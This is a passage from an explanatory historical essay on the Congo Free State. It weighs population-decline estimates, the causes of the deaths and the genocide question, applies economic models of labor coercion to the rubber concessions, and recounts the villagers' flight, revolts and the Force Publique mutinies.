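Another way to test the estimates is to turn them into annual rates. Thirty-nine years passed between 1885 and 1924. Romaniuk thinks that the ordinary death rate in colonial times was probably 40 per 1,000 inhabitants a year, or higher. If births had otherwise balanced deaths at that level, each estimate would require the following:

| Population in 1885 | Decline by 1924 | Average decline per year | Births per 1,000, if deaths stayed at 40 | Deaths per 1,000, if births stayed at 40 |
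|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 10 million | 1.8% | 22 | 58 |
| 15 million | 5 million | 1.0% | 30 | 50 |
| 11.2 million | 1.2 million | 0.3% | 37 | 43 |

A fall from 20 million could combine low births with high deaths, such as 31 births and 49 deaths per 1,000 people a year. In any combination, deaths across the entire country would have had to exceed births by an average of 18 per 1,000 a year for thirty-nine years. The Kuba lost a quarter of their population in nineteen years, or about 1.5 per cent a year. The whole Congo, including regions that Leopold's officials hardly reached, would have had to shrink faster than that for twice as long. Low births alone could not have caused such a fall. When Romaniuk directed a national survey in 1955–57, only 9 per cent of the population lived in areas with a birth rate below 25 per 1,000.

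A fall from 15 million requires deaths to exceed births by 10 per 1,000 people each year. This is a severe gap, but epidemics and a drop in births could plausibly produce it together.

The smallest decline requires a gap of only 3 per 1,000, but this is a national average, so it could be consistent with the much worse conditions that Casement and the Commission of Inquiry described. Romaniuk puts the rubber concessions at no more than 25 per cent of the territory. If a quarter of 11.2 million people lived there and half of them were lost, the loss would be 1.4 million, slightly more than the entire national decline. The commission of 1919 could therefore have been right about the worst districts even if it was wrong about the country as a whole. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many people lived in the concessions, and officials also forced people to collect rubber in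 the state domain.

These figures are estimates of population decline, which can come from fewer births as well as more deaths. A fall from 15 to 10 million, for example, could have happened without any extra deaths if deaths stayed at 40 per 1,000 and births dropped from 40 to 30. The missing 5 million would then be people who were never born. If births stayed at 40 and deaths rose to 50, there were about 5 million extra deaths. If the population would have grown without Leopold, there could have been more than 5 million. The testimony rules out the first case, but it isn't enough to determine how many extra deaths there were.

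### Killing and hunger

There is no national total for people killed by soldiers and sentries. Vansina's local work on the Kuba and the neighbouring Kete suggests that violence killed less than 5 per cent of the population there. Abir and Anversoise had a worse reputation than anyone in the Kasai, so the share was probably higher in their concessions. Even 5 per cent of a population of 10 to 15 million would be 500,000 to 750,000 people, although Vansina warned against this kind of extrapolation.

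The quota caused hunger by leaving men little time to farm. In the Abir concession, men normally cleared new fields. When they stopped, women had to keep planting the old ones, and the exhausted soil yielded less each year. Sentries also took crops and animals. Famine struck the Bonginda post in 1899, and in 1900 missionaries reported a "terrible famine" throughout the concession.

### Disease

Sleeping sickness was the most feared of the epidemics. The tsetse fly carries the parasite that causes it, and the disease is usually fatal without treatment. By one estimate it killed 500,000 people in the Congo in 1901 alone. That would be between 3 and 5 per cent of the population, about as many deaths as would normally occur from all causes together, so the figure is somewhat doubtful. But the epidemic was real. It also struck much of central Africa outside Leopold's territory, and some of its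 victims would have died under any government.

Free State officials blamed the population decline on sleeping sickness and smallpox to defend their labor policy. Later colonial doctors were sometimes franker. In 1920 one of them, Dryepondt, named sleeping sickness as the main cause, but added that Europeans had unknowingly spread it when they opened routes from the coast into the interior. Porters, soldiers and steamer crews travelled much farther than most villagers had before, and people who fled the rubber quota carried infections with them.

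The same traffic spread smallpox and dysentery. According to Vansina, dysentery could kill between 30 and 60 per cent of the people in areas where it became established, and malnutrition made people less able to survive any of these diseases. Crowding must have made matters worse, because the rubber posts kept hungry prisoners together in small huts. Vansina estimated that influenza killed about 5 per cent of the Congolese, but the great pandemic came in 1918, when the trade in wild rubber had nearly ended. An estimate that compares the population in 1885 with that in 1924 also includes those deaths.

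### Fewer births

Romaniuk doubts that extra deaths explain the decline at all. He argues that it occurred mainly in the central basin and the northeast, and that its main cause was infertility from venereal disease. His 1955–57 survey asked women of different ages about the children they had borne, and some of the oldest had started families before 1900. In the worst regions, nearly half of all women had never given birth to a living child. Women had an average of 5.9 children across the country, but only 3.7 in Tshuapa, a district in the central basin, and 2.9 in Bas-Uélé in the northeast. In one Tshuapa territory, where 40 per cent of women were childless, women in a village near Boende surrounded Romaniuk and asked him for medicine so that they could have children.

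This evidence is better than almost anything else in the debate because it comes from systematic interviews. It also explains why some districts failed to recover for decades. The colonial government misunderstood the problem for years. In 1912 the Commission for the Protection of Natives blamed abortion and wanted the police to prosecute it mercilessly.

The survey is much weaker evidence about deaths. Romaniuk's staff interviewed women who had survived, so the survey could not include families that had died out around 1900. He points out that the territory of Gemena had a birth rate of 56 per 1,000, although it lay in the rubber zone. This shows that rubber collection was not always followed by infertility, but a high birth rate in the 1950s is compatible with any number of deaths fifty years earlier. He also argues that Leopold's state was too small to do much damage, citing the Force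 Publique's 3,500 African soldiers in 1892. But that was just before the rubber boom. By the end of the decade the force had about 19,000, and the companies had thousands of sentries as well. He is also not entirely consistent, since elsewhere in the same paper he blames the depopulation mainly on sleeping sickness.

Romaniuk traces the venereal infections to the slave traders who raided the east and northeast before the Free State took control, and regards their overlap with the rubber districts as a coincidence. The traders may well have brought the diseases to some regions, but he also says that recruitment and the movement of workers helped spread them. The rubber system moved armed men from village to village and let them take women as they pleased, so it probably spread infections that it had not introduced. Couples also had fewer chances to conceive when the husband spent much of the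 month in the forest or the wife was a hostage.

Sanderson suggests that blaming venereal disease, polygamy and loose morals was convenient because it drew attention away from the exploitation of the population. Of his 154 texts, 30 named venereal disease as a cause of the population's troubles, and 18 of those appeared in the 1940s, when writers also began to blame polygamy and loose morals much more often. These explanations could still be true, and the survey confirmed that births were low in Équateur, the province that contained Tshuapa. But Équateur was also among the areas that had suffered most from Leopold's economic system.

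### Why nobody can divide the deaths by cause

A percentage of deaths for each cause would be misleading even if the records were good. Suppose sentries lock up a woman because her husband has delivered too little rubber. She has eaten badly for months because nobody cleared a new field, and she catches dysentery in the hostage house and dies. A doctor would attribute her death to dysentery, but she might have survived it if she had been well fed, and she might never have caught it at home. If hunger, imprisonment and disease were each necessary to her death, then adding up the lives that would have been saved by removing each cause separately counts her three times.

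The rubber system contributed more to some causes of death than to others. It directly caused the shootings, the deaths in the hostage houses, and much of the hunger in the concessions. It made smallpox and dysentery more deadly by moving people around and weakening them. It probably did the same for sleeping sickness and venereal disease, though nobody can say by how much. It had little to do with the influenza of 1918. According to the historian Roger Anstey, local oral tradition in the Congo holds that rubber killed more people than sleeping sickness or smallpox. This may be because people who had seen hunger and flight come before an epidemic had no reason to treat the epidemic as a separate event.

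### Whether it was genocide

The 1948 UN Genocide Convention defines genocide as certain acts committed with intent to destroy, in whole or in part, a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. Most historians do not apply the word to the Free State, because they find no such intent. Hochschild, whose book did most to publicise the deaths, rejects it. So does the Congolese political scientist Georges Nzongola-Ntalaja, although he compares the scale of the deaths to that of the Holocaust. Van Reybrouck calls what happened a slaughter on a staggering scale, but says it was a by-product of exploitation rather than its purpose.

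Others disagree. Raphael Lemkin, who coined the word "genocide", called the Free State an unambiguous case in an unpublished manuscript from the 1950s. His account is hard to rely on, since he thought that three quarters of the population had been killed and blamed the supposed savagery of African soldiers. Robert Weisbord makes a better argument. He points out that an attempt to eliminate part of a group is enough for genocide. He is right, but the convention still requires an intent to destroy that part. Leopold's officials burned villages to frighten the survivors into working, and Leopold kept the system going for years after he had heard what it did. The disagreement is mostly about whether knowingly continuing such a system amounts to intending its results, or whether the deaths must be the aim.

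Leopold had reasons to want the Congolese alive, and he sometimes acted on them. He invited experts from the Liverpool School of Tropical Medicine to study disease in the Congo, partly to preserve the labor force and partly to quiet his British critics. He also approved colonies where Catholic missionaries would raise orphaned or kidnapped children to be workers and soldiers. More than half of the children sent there died of disease, and thousands more died on the way. On one march to a mission, 62 of 108 boys arrived, and eight of those died within a week. The state wanted these boys as soldiers, so nobody gained from their deaths.

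Most of the other deaths did not depend on anyone wanting them either. To prevent them, Leopold would have had to accept less rubber, leave men enough time to grow food, and stop marching sick and underfed people across the country. Even a ruler who wants his subjects alive and working can let vast numbers of them die if he is unwilling to make such changes.

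## Why did the need for workers lead to force instead of better terms?

An employer who can't find enough workers usually has to offer them more. Abir was short of workers in a very large forest, yet it gave a man who filled his quota about one franc's worth of goods for two weeks' rubber. Economists who study slavery and serfdom argue that where workers are scarce and have their own land, paying them enough to come freely is expensive, so an employer who can force them saves a great deal. Whether he uses force depends on what it costs him and on what the workers could do instead.

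### Free land and unfree people

The best-known version of the argument is in Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), which is based on the historian Vasily Kliuchevsky's account of Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow's wars required more soldiers than its taxes could support, so the government gave soldiers land instead of pay and expected them to live off the peasants who worked it. But there were too few peasants, and they could leave. Richer landowners lured them away, and many moved to newly conquered land in the east. Russian peasants had been free before 1550, but a hundred years later they were serfs.

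Domar explained this with a simple model in which anyone can have good land at first. A man will not work for a landowner who pays him less than he could make on his own farm, and if the landowner pays him that much, the landowner has nothing left over. Giving a few people legal title to all the land changes little while workers can still move, because the owners bid against each other until wages approach what the workers produce. The owners get a substantial income only when the government stops workers from leaving, because they can then take everything the workers produce beyond what they need to live on. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can never all exist at once, although any two can.

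The Congo fits this pattern well. It had 10 to 15 million inhabitants, or four to seven per square kilometre, and Lowes and Montero describe access to labor as a key constraint on rubber production in the concessions. Leopold, like the rulers of Moscow, could not fund his state through taxes and granted land to people who would exploit it for him. His decrees of 1891 and 1892 correspond to the step in which the government gives a few owners title to the land. They removed rival buyers, so a company did not have to match anyone else's price. But an exclusive right to buy rubber did not make anyone gather it. A villager who disliked the price could stay home and farm, so the company had to either pay him more or force him to work.

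Free land does not lead to forced labor everywhere. Domar pointed out that the American North had plenty of land but remained a region of family farms, and that serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death, even though the plague had made workers scarce. He thought the outcome depended on what the government did, which his model could not predict. An encyclopedia entry, *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude*, argues that large systems of slave labor need a powerful state to catch runaways and put down rebellions. The Free State was not powerful in most respects and left much of the coercion to the companies, but it was strong enough to arm them, keep competitors out and send soldiers when a village resisted.

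### How force changes a worker's choice

Domar treated the loss of freedom as something a government imposes all at once. In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) asked instead how much force an employer would choose to pay for. In their model, an employer meets one worker and first decides how much to spend on force. They call this spending "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated papers and friendly courts. At the same time, the employer announces the pay and punishment for each level of output. The worker then accepts or refuses. If he accepts, he decides how hard to work, but the employer sees only what he produces.

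The worker accepts only if he expects to be at least as well off as he would be if he refused. This is the participation condition:

*a*(*w*ʰ − *p*ʰ) + (1 − *a*)(*w*ˡ − *p*ˡ) − *c*(*a*) ≥ *ū* − *g*

The raised letters h and l mean high and low output and are not powers. The third column shows what each symbol stands for in the rubber system.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the rubber concessions |
|---|---|---|
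| *a* | The worker's effort, from 0 to 1, which is also his chance of high output | How hard a man searches, and his chance of a full basket |
| *c*(*a*) | What that effort costs him | Exhaustion, danger and nights in the swamp |
| *w*ʰ, *w*ˡ | His pay after high or low output | A machete for a full basket, a few beads or nothing for a light one |
| *p*ʰ, *p*ˡ | His punishment after high or low output | The whip or prison for a light basket |
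| *ū* | His outside option, meaning the life he could have if he refused and nobody harmed him | Farming, fishing, or selling to another trader |
| *g* | The harm the employer can do to him if he refuses | Sentries, hostage-taking and raids |

The left side is what the worker expects from taking the job, and the right side is what he expects from refusing it. An employer can meet the condition by raising pay, which increases the left side, or by raising *g*, which reduces the right side.

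In an invented example, a man who goes into the forest is certain to fill his basket, so luck and punishment for failure don't matter. What he could produce at home in a fortnight is worth 8 francs to him, and he would want another 4 francs for the hardship of the forest. Without force, the company has to pay him at least 12 francs. If it wants to pay him 1 franc, it has to make refusal 11 francs worse for him. A sentry can easily do that by threatening to flog him or lock up his wife.

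The employer chooses whatever gives him the largest expected profit:

*a*(*Px* − *w*ʰ) − (1 − *a*)*w*ˡ − *ηχ*(*g*)

Here *P* is the price of the product and *x* is the amount the worker produces when he succeeds. The last term is the cost of force. *χ*(*g*) rises faster and faster as the employer adds more force, and *η* measures how expensive force is in general. *η* is low where the law permits coercion and guards are cheap.

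Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that the employer will pay only for high output and punish only low output. Each extra unit of force then lets him cut the successful worker's pay by one unit. Workers who try harder succeed more often and must be paid more often, so force saves him more. At the most profitable level of force, the cost of one more unit equals this expected saving, or *ηχ*′(*g*) = *a*, where *g* is the amount of force, *ηχ*(*g*) is its cost, and *a* is the chance that the worker succeeds. Harder work therefore goes together with more force.

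Employers therefore use more force when the product sells for more, when each worker can produce more, or when force gets cheaper. They use less when workers have better alternatives. The worker ends up with *ū* − *g*, whatever he produces. People often gain from working for a more productive firm in an ordinary labor market, but here they lose because their employer has more reason to coerce them. Villagers were therefore worse off for living in forests full of rubber.

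Force always leaves the employer and the worker worse off in total, because the worker loses more than the employer gains. If force is easy enough to use, the worker also puts in more effort than the extra output is worth. This plausibly describes the Abir concession, where men spent most of each fortnight looking for rubber while their families ran short of food.

### Was force cheaper than a fair wage?

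The surviving figures allow a rough comparison between the price of rubber and what gatherers received for it. According to Lowes and Montero, the price rose from 6.20 francs per kilogram in 1894 to more than 10 francs in 1898. Most of the Congo's rubber went on sale in Antwerp. A kilogram cost Abir 1.35 francs in 1897, of which gatherers received 0.25 francs in goods and 1.10 francs covered everything else.

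Guards were very cheap. A sentry earned around 36 francs a year, less than the price in Europe of 4 kg of rubber, which was one man's quota for a fortnight. If Abir had between 4,400 and 8,800 armed men and exported 600 to 800 tons a year, their pay came to an estimated 0.20 to 0.53 francs per kilogram. The comparison below adds 0.50 francs per kilogram, although Abir's recorded costs may already include some of this pay, so it probably overstates what the guards cost.

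The wage that would have attracted volunteers is much harder to estimate. Some such wage existed, because villagers were selling rubber to traders before the decrees. Three guesses cover a wide range:

- At 1 franc per kilogram, a man would earn 4 francs for a full fortnightly quota, nearly three times what a workman at the post earned in the same time.
- At 3 francs per kilogram, he would earn the 12 francs assumed in the example above.
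- At 8.25 francs per kilogram, he would earn 33 francs. This comes from the eight-man settlement near Coquilhatville that owed the state goods worth 132 francs a week. If each man could have sold his share freely, he would have given up 33 francs a fortnight to gather rubber instead. The figure is almost certainly too high, since women did part of the work and the settlement could barely deliver the goods even under threat.

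With rubber at 10 francs, the company's position per kilogram would have been as follows:

| Method | Paid to gatherer | Guards | Transport, duty and other costs | Left for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.25 | 0.50 (estimate) | 1.10 | 8.15 |
| Volunteers, low guess | 1.00 | none | 1.10 | 7.90 |
| Volunteers, middle guess | 3.00 | none | 1.10 | 5.90 |
| Volunteers, high guess | 8.25 | none | 1.10 | 0.65 |

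On these figures, force was cheaper than any wage above 0.75 francs per kilogram. If 1 franc would have been enough, terrorising the population saved the companies only 0.25 francs per kilogram, and the cost of ammunition might have cancelled that saving. Lowes and Montero report that one Abir post received 17,600 rifle cartridges in 1903. If all 49 posts received as many, and a cartridge cost 0.25 francs (both assumptions), ammunition added about 0.30 francs per kilogram.

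The middle guess is more realistic, given how much men hated the work. At that wage, the company could have paid gatherers twelve times what it did and still kept more than half of the sale price. It would have earned about 2.25 francs less per kilogram, or roughly 1.6 million francs less a year on 700 tons. So the companies needed force to make as much money as they did, but not to stay in business, at least while rubber sold for 10 francs. At the high guess, paying volunteers would have left almost no profit at that price, and a loss at about 7 francs, the price implied by Casement's figures for 1903. Free workers would then have kept nearly everything they produced, as Domar expected.

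Better pay might have brought in more rubber, which would have made up for some of the lost profit. By Domar's test, a slave owner motivated by profit frees his slaves only if a free worker's additional output is worth more than his additional cost. At 3 francs per kilogram, the company would have needed about 38 per cent more rubber to match the profit it made with force. That is a lot to expect of men who already spent most of their time collecting rubber.

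Sentries cost the company little partly because they made up the rest of their pay by robbing villages. The company's accounts recorded the 36 francs but not what the villagers lost.

### What scarcity does

Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that when workers become scarce because many have died or left, employers may use either more force or less. With fewer workers, less of the product reaches the market, so its price rises and employers have more reason to use force. But employers of free labor also become short of workers and offer higher wages, which makes running away more attractive and force less profitable. Coercion increases if the value of what workers produce rises by more than the value of what they could get by leaving.

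A runaway may also fall into the hands of another employer who uses force. Acemoglu and Wolitzky include this in the outside option:

*ū* = *ũ*(*L*) − [*γ* / (1 − *γ*)]*G*

*L* is the number of workers in the part of the economy that uses force, and *ũ*(*L*) is the wage a worker could earn outside it, which rises as *L* falls. *G* is the average amount of force that employers use, and *γ* (gamma) is the chance that a runaway ends up with another coercive employer. Each unit of *G* lowers every worker's outside option by one unit if that chance is 50 per cent, and by nine units if it is 90 per cent. A man who left the Abir concession could easily end up owing rubber or food to Leopold's officials in the state domain.

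This explains why labor shortages had opposite effects in different parts of Europe. In the west, peasants could go to the towns, and the shortage after the Black Death helped to free them. In the east, where towns were few and weak and western Europe was buying large amounts of grain, landowners tightened serfdom. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, studied 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757 and found that more land per worker led to more coercion overall, although the effect weakened as land became more plentiful. Serfdom already existed there, so their result is weak evidence about why it begins.

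Like eastern Europe, the Congo had strong foreign demand and few places to earn a free wage. But a death in the Abir concession hardly affected the world price of rubber, because rubber also came from the Amazon and West Africa. It also did little to raise wages elsewhere, because hardly anyone was offering free employment. Both effects that Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe were therefore probably weak. The population could fall a long way without giving the companies any reason to treat the survivors better, because the high price of rubber and the low cost of guards depended little on how many villagers were left.

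### Getting effort without care

Some work is easier to force than other work. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguished tasks that depend mainly on effort from those that depend mainly on care. The threat of pain can make someone carry more or walk faster, but it works badly when a task requires attention or judgment, because fear and anger impair both and a resentful worker can easily do damage that nobody notices until later.

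In the silver mines of Potosí, in what is now Bolivia, forced laborers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled men who cut it from the rock were free. In the gold workings of the Chocó in Colombia, where slaves washed gold out of river deposits, owners freed slaves unusually often. Fenoaltea attributed this to the care the work required. A careless worker could also ruin much more in a Roman vineyard than on an American slave plantation. He estimated that an American slave worked with about $200 worth of easily damaged property, including buildings, animals and tools, which was a quarter of the price of an average slave. In a Roman vineyard, the planting alone was worth about as much as the slave.

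One of his cases, the turpentine farms of the American South, is especially close to rubber. Apart from prison gangs, these farms were the last places in the region to drive workers with pain, and they kept doing so after slavery ended. Workers drained resin for turpentine from cuts in pine trees, so this too was forest work whose output a foreman could measure.

Gathering rubber took mostly effort, and a company could tell whether a man had made that effort by weighing his basket. This mattered because no company could have sent a guard into the forest with every gatherer.

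Weighing a man's rubber did not show how he had treated the vine, which was easier to damage than the rubber trees of the French Congo and West Africa. Cutting the vine carefully brought him no more rubber, so if he was short of time, he had good reason to take as much latex as he could and leave the vine to die. The sentries who were supposed to prevent this did not go into the forest with the men. By 1905, according to Lowes and Montero, the rubber of the upper Congo basin was nearly exhausted.

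Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern without appealing to psychology. If a more productive workplace leads to more coercion, workers benefit from making it less productive, even through sabotage. Villagers may well have had this motive, since the company would leave a forest once its rubber was gone, but haste is enough to explain most of the damage.

### Where the theory fits the Congo, and where it doesn't

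The broad pattern is what the economists would expect. Violence grew in the 1890s along with the price of rubber, and it was worst where companies had exclusive rights and armed guards. The Kuba, in the Kasai, apparently fared better while traders there still competed. This evidence can't isolate the effects of rubber prices and competition, because the state's army was also expanding in the 1890s and epidemics make the Kasai hard to compare with other regions.

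Lake Tumba is a better comparison because the place and the rulers stayed the same while the effort needed to force people to work changed. After years of fighting, the state gave up on rubber there and took food and copal instead, which required far fewer soldiers. Officials who cared only about domination might have kept demanding rubber. But the state still used a great deal of violence to get the food, so the difficulty of enforcing rubber collection changed what it demanded more than how it treated people.

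Frequent punishment also partly fits the theory. An employer who could see how hard each man worked would only need to threaten punishment, and would never have to punish anyone who obeyed. But an agent at a rubber post saw only how much rubber each man brought in. A man's basket might be light because he had been lazy or because he had found no vines, and the agent flogged him in either case.

A threat makes people work harder only if hard work helps them avoid the punishment. Most gatherers could not meet the quota however hard they worked, so an agent who punished everyone who missed it gave them little reason to try. He might still have got more rubber by punishing those who brought in the least more severely than the rest, but many of the quotas seem to have been set by men who wanted as much as possible, rather than carefully chosen as incentives.

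Domar's theory also has trouble explaining the hunger. He assumed that owners would take what their workers produced beyond subsistence, and he noted that Russian serfs survived and multiplied while working for themselves half the time or less. Abir left many of its gatherers about four days in fourteen to work for themselves, and the result was famine. An employer who needs workers next year should leave them enough time to feed themselves, unless he doesn't expect to be there next year or doesn't pay to replace them.

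Killing is harder still to explain. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's basic model covers only one round of work and assumes that punishment costs the employer nothing, so it leaves out the future labor a company loses when it kills a worker. They show that their main results still hold in versions where punishment costs the employer something. To explain killing, the model would also have to include people learning from what happens to others.

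A general need for labor was poor protection for any one laborer, because a company could profit from murdering one person if that frightened the others into producing more. Suppose a company has 100 gatherers in a village and its sentries kill one. If the other 99 are frightened enough to bring in 2 per cent more rubber each, the company ends up with slightly more than before. The calculation fails if the survivors run away, fight back or have no more rubber to find, and it doesn't show that killing a large share of a village would be profitable.

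Other kinds of violence occurred because employers could not watch their own armed men. An officer who demanded a hand for every cartridge was relying on something easy to measure, just as an agent did when he weighed a basket, and he received hands cut from people who had not been shot. The sentries who mutilated a woman and a boy for their copper rings were stealing for themselves. Both kinds of violence benefited someone within the system but not the company.

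Some of the cruelty served nobody. A hostage was useful to Abir only while her husband could get her back, so the women who starved in the hostage houses were a loss even to the company, and feeding them would have cost very little. After soldiers beat off a young man's hands with rifle butts, he could never gather rubber.

### Terror and racism

The anthropologist Michael Taussig thought this kind of excess was a reason to doubt the economic explanation. In *Culture of Terror—Space of Death* (1984), he wrote about the Putumayo, a rubber district in the Amazon where Casement later investigated similar crimes. Casement concluded that nearly all the flogging there was meant to produce more rubber. Taussig did not think a business motive could explain why men tortured and killed workers they were short of.

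Taussig looked instead at what the rubber company's employees believed. They lived in small, isolated groups among people they thought of as savages and cannibals, and they frightened each other with stories about them. In Taussig's account, these stories made extreme violence seem natural, and the employees came to commit the savagery they feared from the Indians. Terror then became a way of life that continued whether or not it produced rubber. *Cultura del terror*, a Spanish version of the essay, describes such terror as built on the same images of savagery and paradise as civilization, rather than as civilization's opposite.

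The conditions he describes also existed in the Congo. One or two Europeans ran each post, surrounded by people whose language they often didn't speak and whom they had good reason to fear. In their reports, officers treated villagers as a wartime enemy, and it is difficult to explain the killings near Bolobo over late goats and chickens by the high price of rubber.

Economists reasonably reply that violence can look pointless when one considers only the victim and still be useful because it makes others comply. Villages that heard about the killings near Bolobo probably delivered their goats on time. Violence that did not benefit the company often benefited the man who committed it, as with the sentries who stole. But if every seemingly useless killing counts as a warning, no killing could be evidence against the theory. The theory is more convincing where violence rose and fell with what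 the employers stood to gain, as it did in part at Lake Tumba, than where one has to assume that the violence influenced anyone else.

Taussig's explanation also has limits. Europeans in many colonies held similar beliefs about Africans, so these beliefs alone cannot explain why the rubber concessions were so much worse than most places. Nor do they explain why sentries took wives hostage and left husbands free to gather rubber. African soldiers and sentries also carried out most of the violence. Some of them may have despised the villagers as strangers, but European racism was hardly their motive. That racism better explains why their employers allowed the violence.

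Racism also affected the economic calculation. The employer in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model gives no weight to the worker's suffering, and people find it much easier to ignore the suffering of workers they consider less than fully human. Racism also reduced the risk of using force, because Europeans who killed Africans seldom faced consequences more serious than the fine in the Bolobo case.

Prejudice probably led employers to underestimate what wages could achieve. Anyone who believed, as even the Commission of Inquiry did, that the Congolese were idle by nature would expect higher pay to fail and see no point in trying it. Yet villagers had once sold rubber willingly, and when Casement offered wages at Ikoko, more men came than he needed.

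## Why could Congolese workers not bargain with their indispensability?

Although the companies could not replace the Congolese workforce, they could do without almost any individual worker. Abir listed about 47,000 gatherers. At an output of 700 tons a year and a profit of about 8 francs per kilogram, if 100 gatherers from one village had refused to work for a month, the company would have lost roughly 1,000 francs of profit, or 0.2 per cent of its monthly total. If all 47,000 had refused, it would have lost about 475,000 francs and had nothing to sell. Only a refusal on something like that scale could have given the gatherers the power to win better treatment by threatening to withhold their labor.

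To bargain, the gatherers had to stop work together and hold out until the company gave in. In a peaceful strike they would have had the advantage. A Belgian miner on strike lost his wage and soon had trouble feeding his children, but a rubber gatherer on strike would have lost about a franc's worth of goods a fortnight and gained the time to clear a field. The company therefore had to make refusal dangerous, and its methods also made it hard for villagers to act together.

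### How the companies divided the villages

Taking hostages broke up a strike by putting pressure on each household separately. A man could manage for months without the company's knives and beads, but not while his wife was starving in a hut at the post. He would probably get her back if he gave in, whatever his neighbours did, but he might lose her for nothing if he held out and they gave in. Each man therefore had a strong reason to go back to the forest early, even if they would all have been better off holding out.

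Villagers could not easily win over the guards either, because most guards came from other parts of the Congo. A guard with cousins in the village might have warned them of a raid or refused to shoot. Guards from elsewhere who had robbed and beaten villagers had to rely on the company to protect them from retaliation.

The head sentry in each village, the *kapita*, recruited eight to ten bodyguards and then targeted the men whom people respected. He made the heads of families carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves, took their wives and daughters, and whipped or killed anyone who challenged him. Because most able-bodied men were away in the forest, nobody was left to run the village, and some sentries began settling disputes as the elders had done. In Lingala, a common language of the region, *kapita* now means "chief".

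A village needed someone to organise a refusal and speak for it. The chief was the obvious person, but the companies replaced uncooperative chiefs, often with men who had no traditional claim to the position and so owed it to the company. Even a chief who sided with his people risked prison if they fell short. The company also held chiefs responsible when men who had moved away failed to deliver, which gave chiefs a reason to stop people from leaving.

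An effective strike would also have had to spread across hundreds of villages, few of which had ever shared a government. People in the northern forests relied on small groups of kin. The ethnographic records that Lowes and Montero use cover only five peoples inside the two big concessions, but none of the five had a centralised state before the companies came. Historians also report that the more centralised societies of the southern Congo resisted the companies better.

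Inferior weapons further weakened the villagers' position. They fought mainly with spears, bows and some old muskets, while the companies' post guards had breech-loading rifles. The Brussels conference of 1890, which let Leopold tax imports, also restricted the sale of modern rifles to Africans across most of the continent. If a village rose alone, the police commander at Basankusu could bring all his available soldiers upriver by steamer to fight it. Several villages rising at once could stretch his forces, but they had to coordinate while sentries watched them.

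### Flight

Many people left instead. Near Bolobo, Casement met refugees from Leopold's crown domain who had left because they expected to be killed for bringing in too little rubber or to die looking for it. Local people had taken them in. Others crossed the river into French territory. Hochschild cites a French estimate that about 30,000 had done so by 1900. People in the Abir concession tried to leave in large groups for the French Congo or the south, and the company sent armed men to stop them.

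Fleeing could save a family, but it was a poor way to bargain. A worker who left deprived the company of his labor but gained nothing from the company in return, and the people who stayed might have to make up his share. Refugees also arrived with no crops planted. From 1899 the French government handed much of the French Congo to concession companies modelled on Leopold's, so crossing the border became less of an escape.

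Nobody knows how many people fled. Lowes and Montero found no data on migration in the rubber years, and they note that the companies used lists of men to keep people in their villages. Rivers were the main routes, and the concessions followed the river basins, so a family leaving by water had to pass company posts.

### Revolts

The porters who carried goods around the rapids had more bargaining power than the gatherers, because a revolt in one district along their road could hold up the whole colony. In December 1893, a chief named Nzansu led a rising there. His men killed Eugène Rommel, a state agent notorious for seizing people as porters, and burned his station and two others. They spared a Swedish mission nearby. Hochschild writes that Nzansu held out for eight months against the Force Publique and that fighting flared up for about five years more.

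The state responded by burning villages rather than offering porters better terms. It needed the road badly enough to pay for a war over it, and it was already building the railway that would make the porters unnecessary. Workers who control a bottleneck can do more damage by stopping work, but this gives their employer a stronger reason to crush them or find a way to do without them.

The Budja, who lived in the Anversoise concession, fought the rubber quota from the late 1890s until about 1905. According to Hochschild, they and the Boa, a people farther east, raised more than 5,000 men and fought from deep in the forest. Edgar Canisius, an American who worked for Anversoise, took part in a campaign against the Budja in 1900. He wrote that his side had killed more than 900 men, women and children in six weeks, and that a successful campaign was expected to add 20 tons of rubber to the monthly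 harvest.

The 900 people killed would have added little to the company's output. Abir's gatherers each produced about 15 kg of rubber a year on average. If all 900 of the dead had been gatherers, and as productive as Abir's, they would have supplied about 13 tons a year, while the campaign was supposed to bring in 240. The company could kill that many people and still expect to gain, provided that the survivors went to work. But the Budja kept fighting for years after the campaign, so the company may never have profited from it.

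Abir met armed resistance from the start. In 1892, villagers at Basankusu killed the two state employees who had come to set up the company's headquarters. Threats from local people forced the company to move its first post on the Lopori river, and at Befori it began collecting rubber only after a series of bloody fights. In the first seven months of 1905, villagers killed or wounded 142 sentries, an estimated 1.6 to 3.2 per cent of the company's armed men. That was a serious loss for such a short time, but sentries were cheap and easy to replace.

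Revolts raised the cost of force, and by 1906 Abir had given up direct control of its concession to the state. The rubber vines were nearly gone by then too, so it is hard to say how much the resistance contributed. Villagers sometimes made a district unprofitable or drove the company out for a while, but they do not seem to have won better pay or a lower quota in exchange for going back to work.

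### The soldiers

The soldiers of the Force Publique had all the advantages that would have helped the villagers bargain. They had rifles and training, lived together, and far outnumbered their European officers. Leopold could not have held the Congo without them. They mutinied on a large scale three times.

In July 1895, soldiers at Luluabourg, in the Kasai, killed their commander, Mathieu Pelzer, who was known for brutal floggings. Many of them had once served Ngongo Lutete, a war leader allied with the state until its officers shot him in 1893. The mutineers captured other posts and defeated some of the first troops the state sent after them. Later expeditions broke up the main force, but according to Hochschild, two of its corporals were still fighting when they died in 1908.

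The second mutiny was larger. In 1897 Leopold sent about 3,000 soldiers, and roughly as many porters and other followers, towards the upper Nile under Baron Francis Dhanis. The advance column mutinied in February, killed most of its officers, and then routed Dhanis's main force. A French priest whom the mutineers captured and treated well recorded their grievances, including that an officer had killed sixty soldiers in one day because they refused to work on a Sunday. The rebels held out in the east until 1900, when about 2,000 of them and their porters crossed into German territory and gave up their weapons in return for permission to settle.

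In April 1900, soldiers at Shinkakasa, the fort that protected the capital, Boma, turned its guns on the town. They failed to take it, and the survivors fled.

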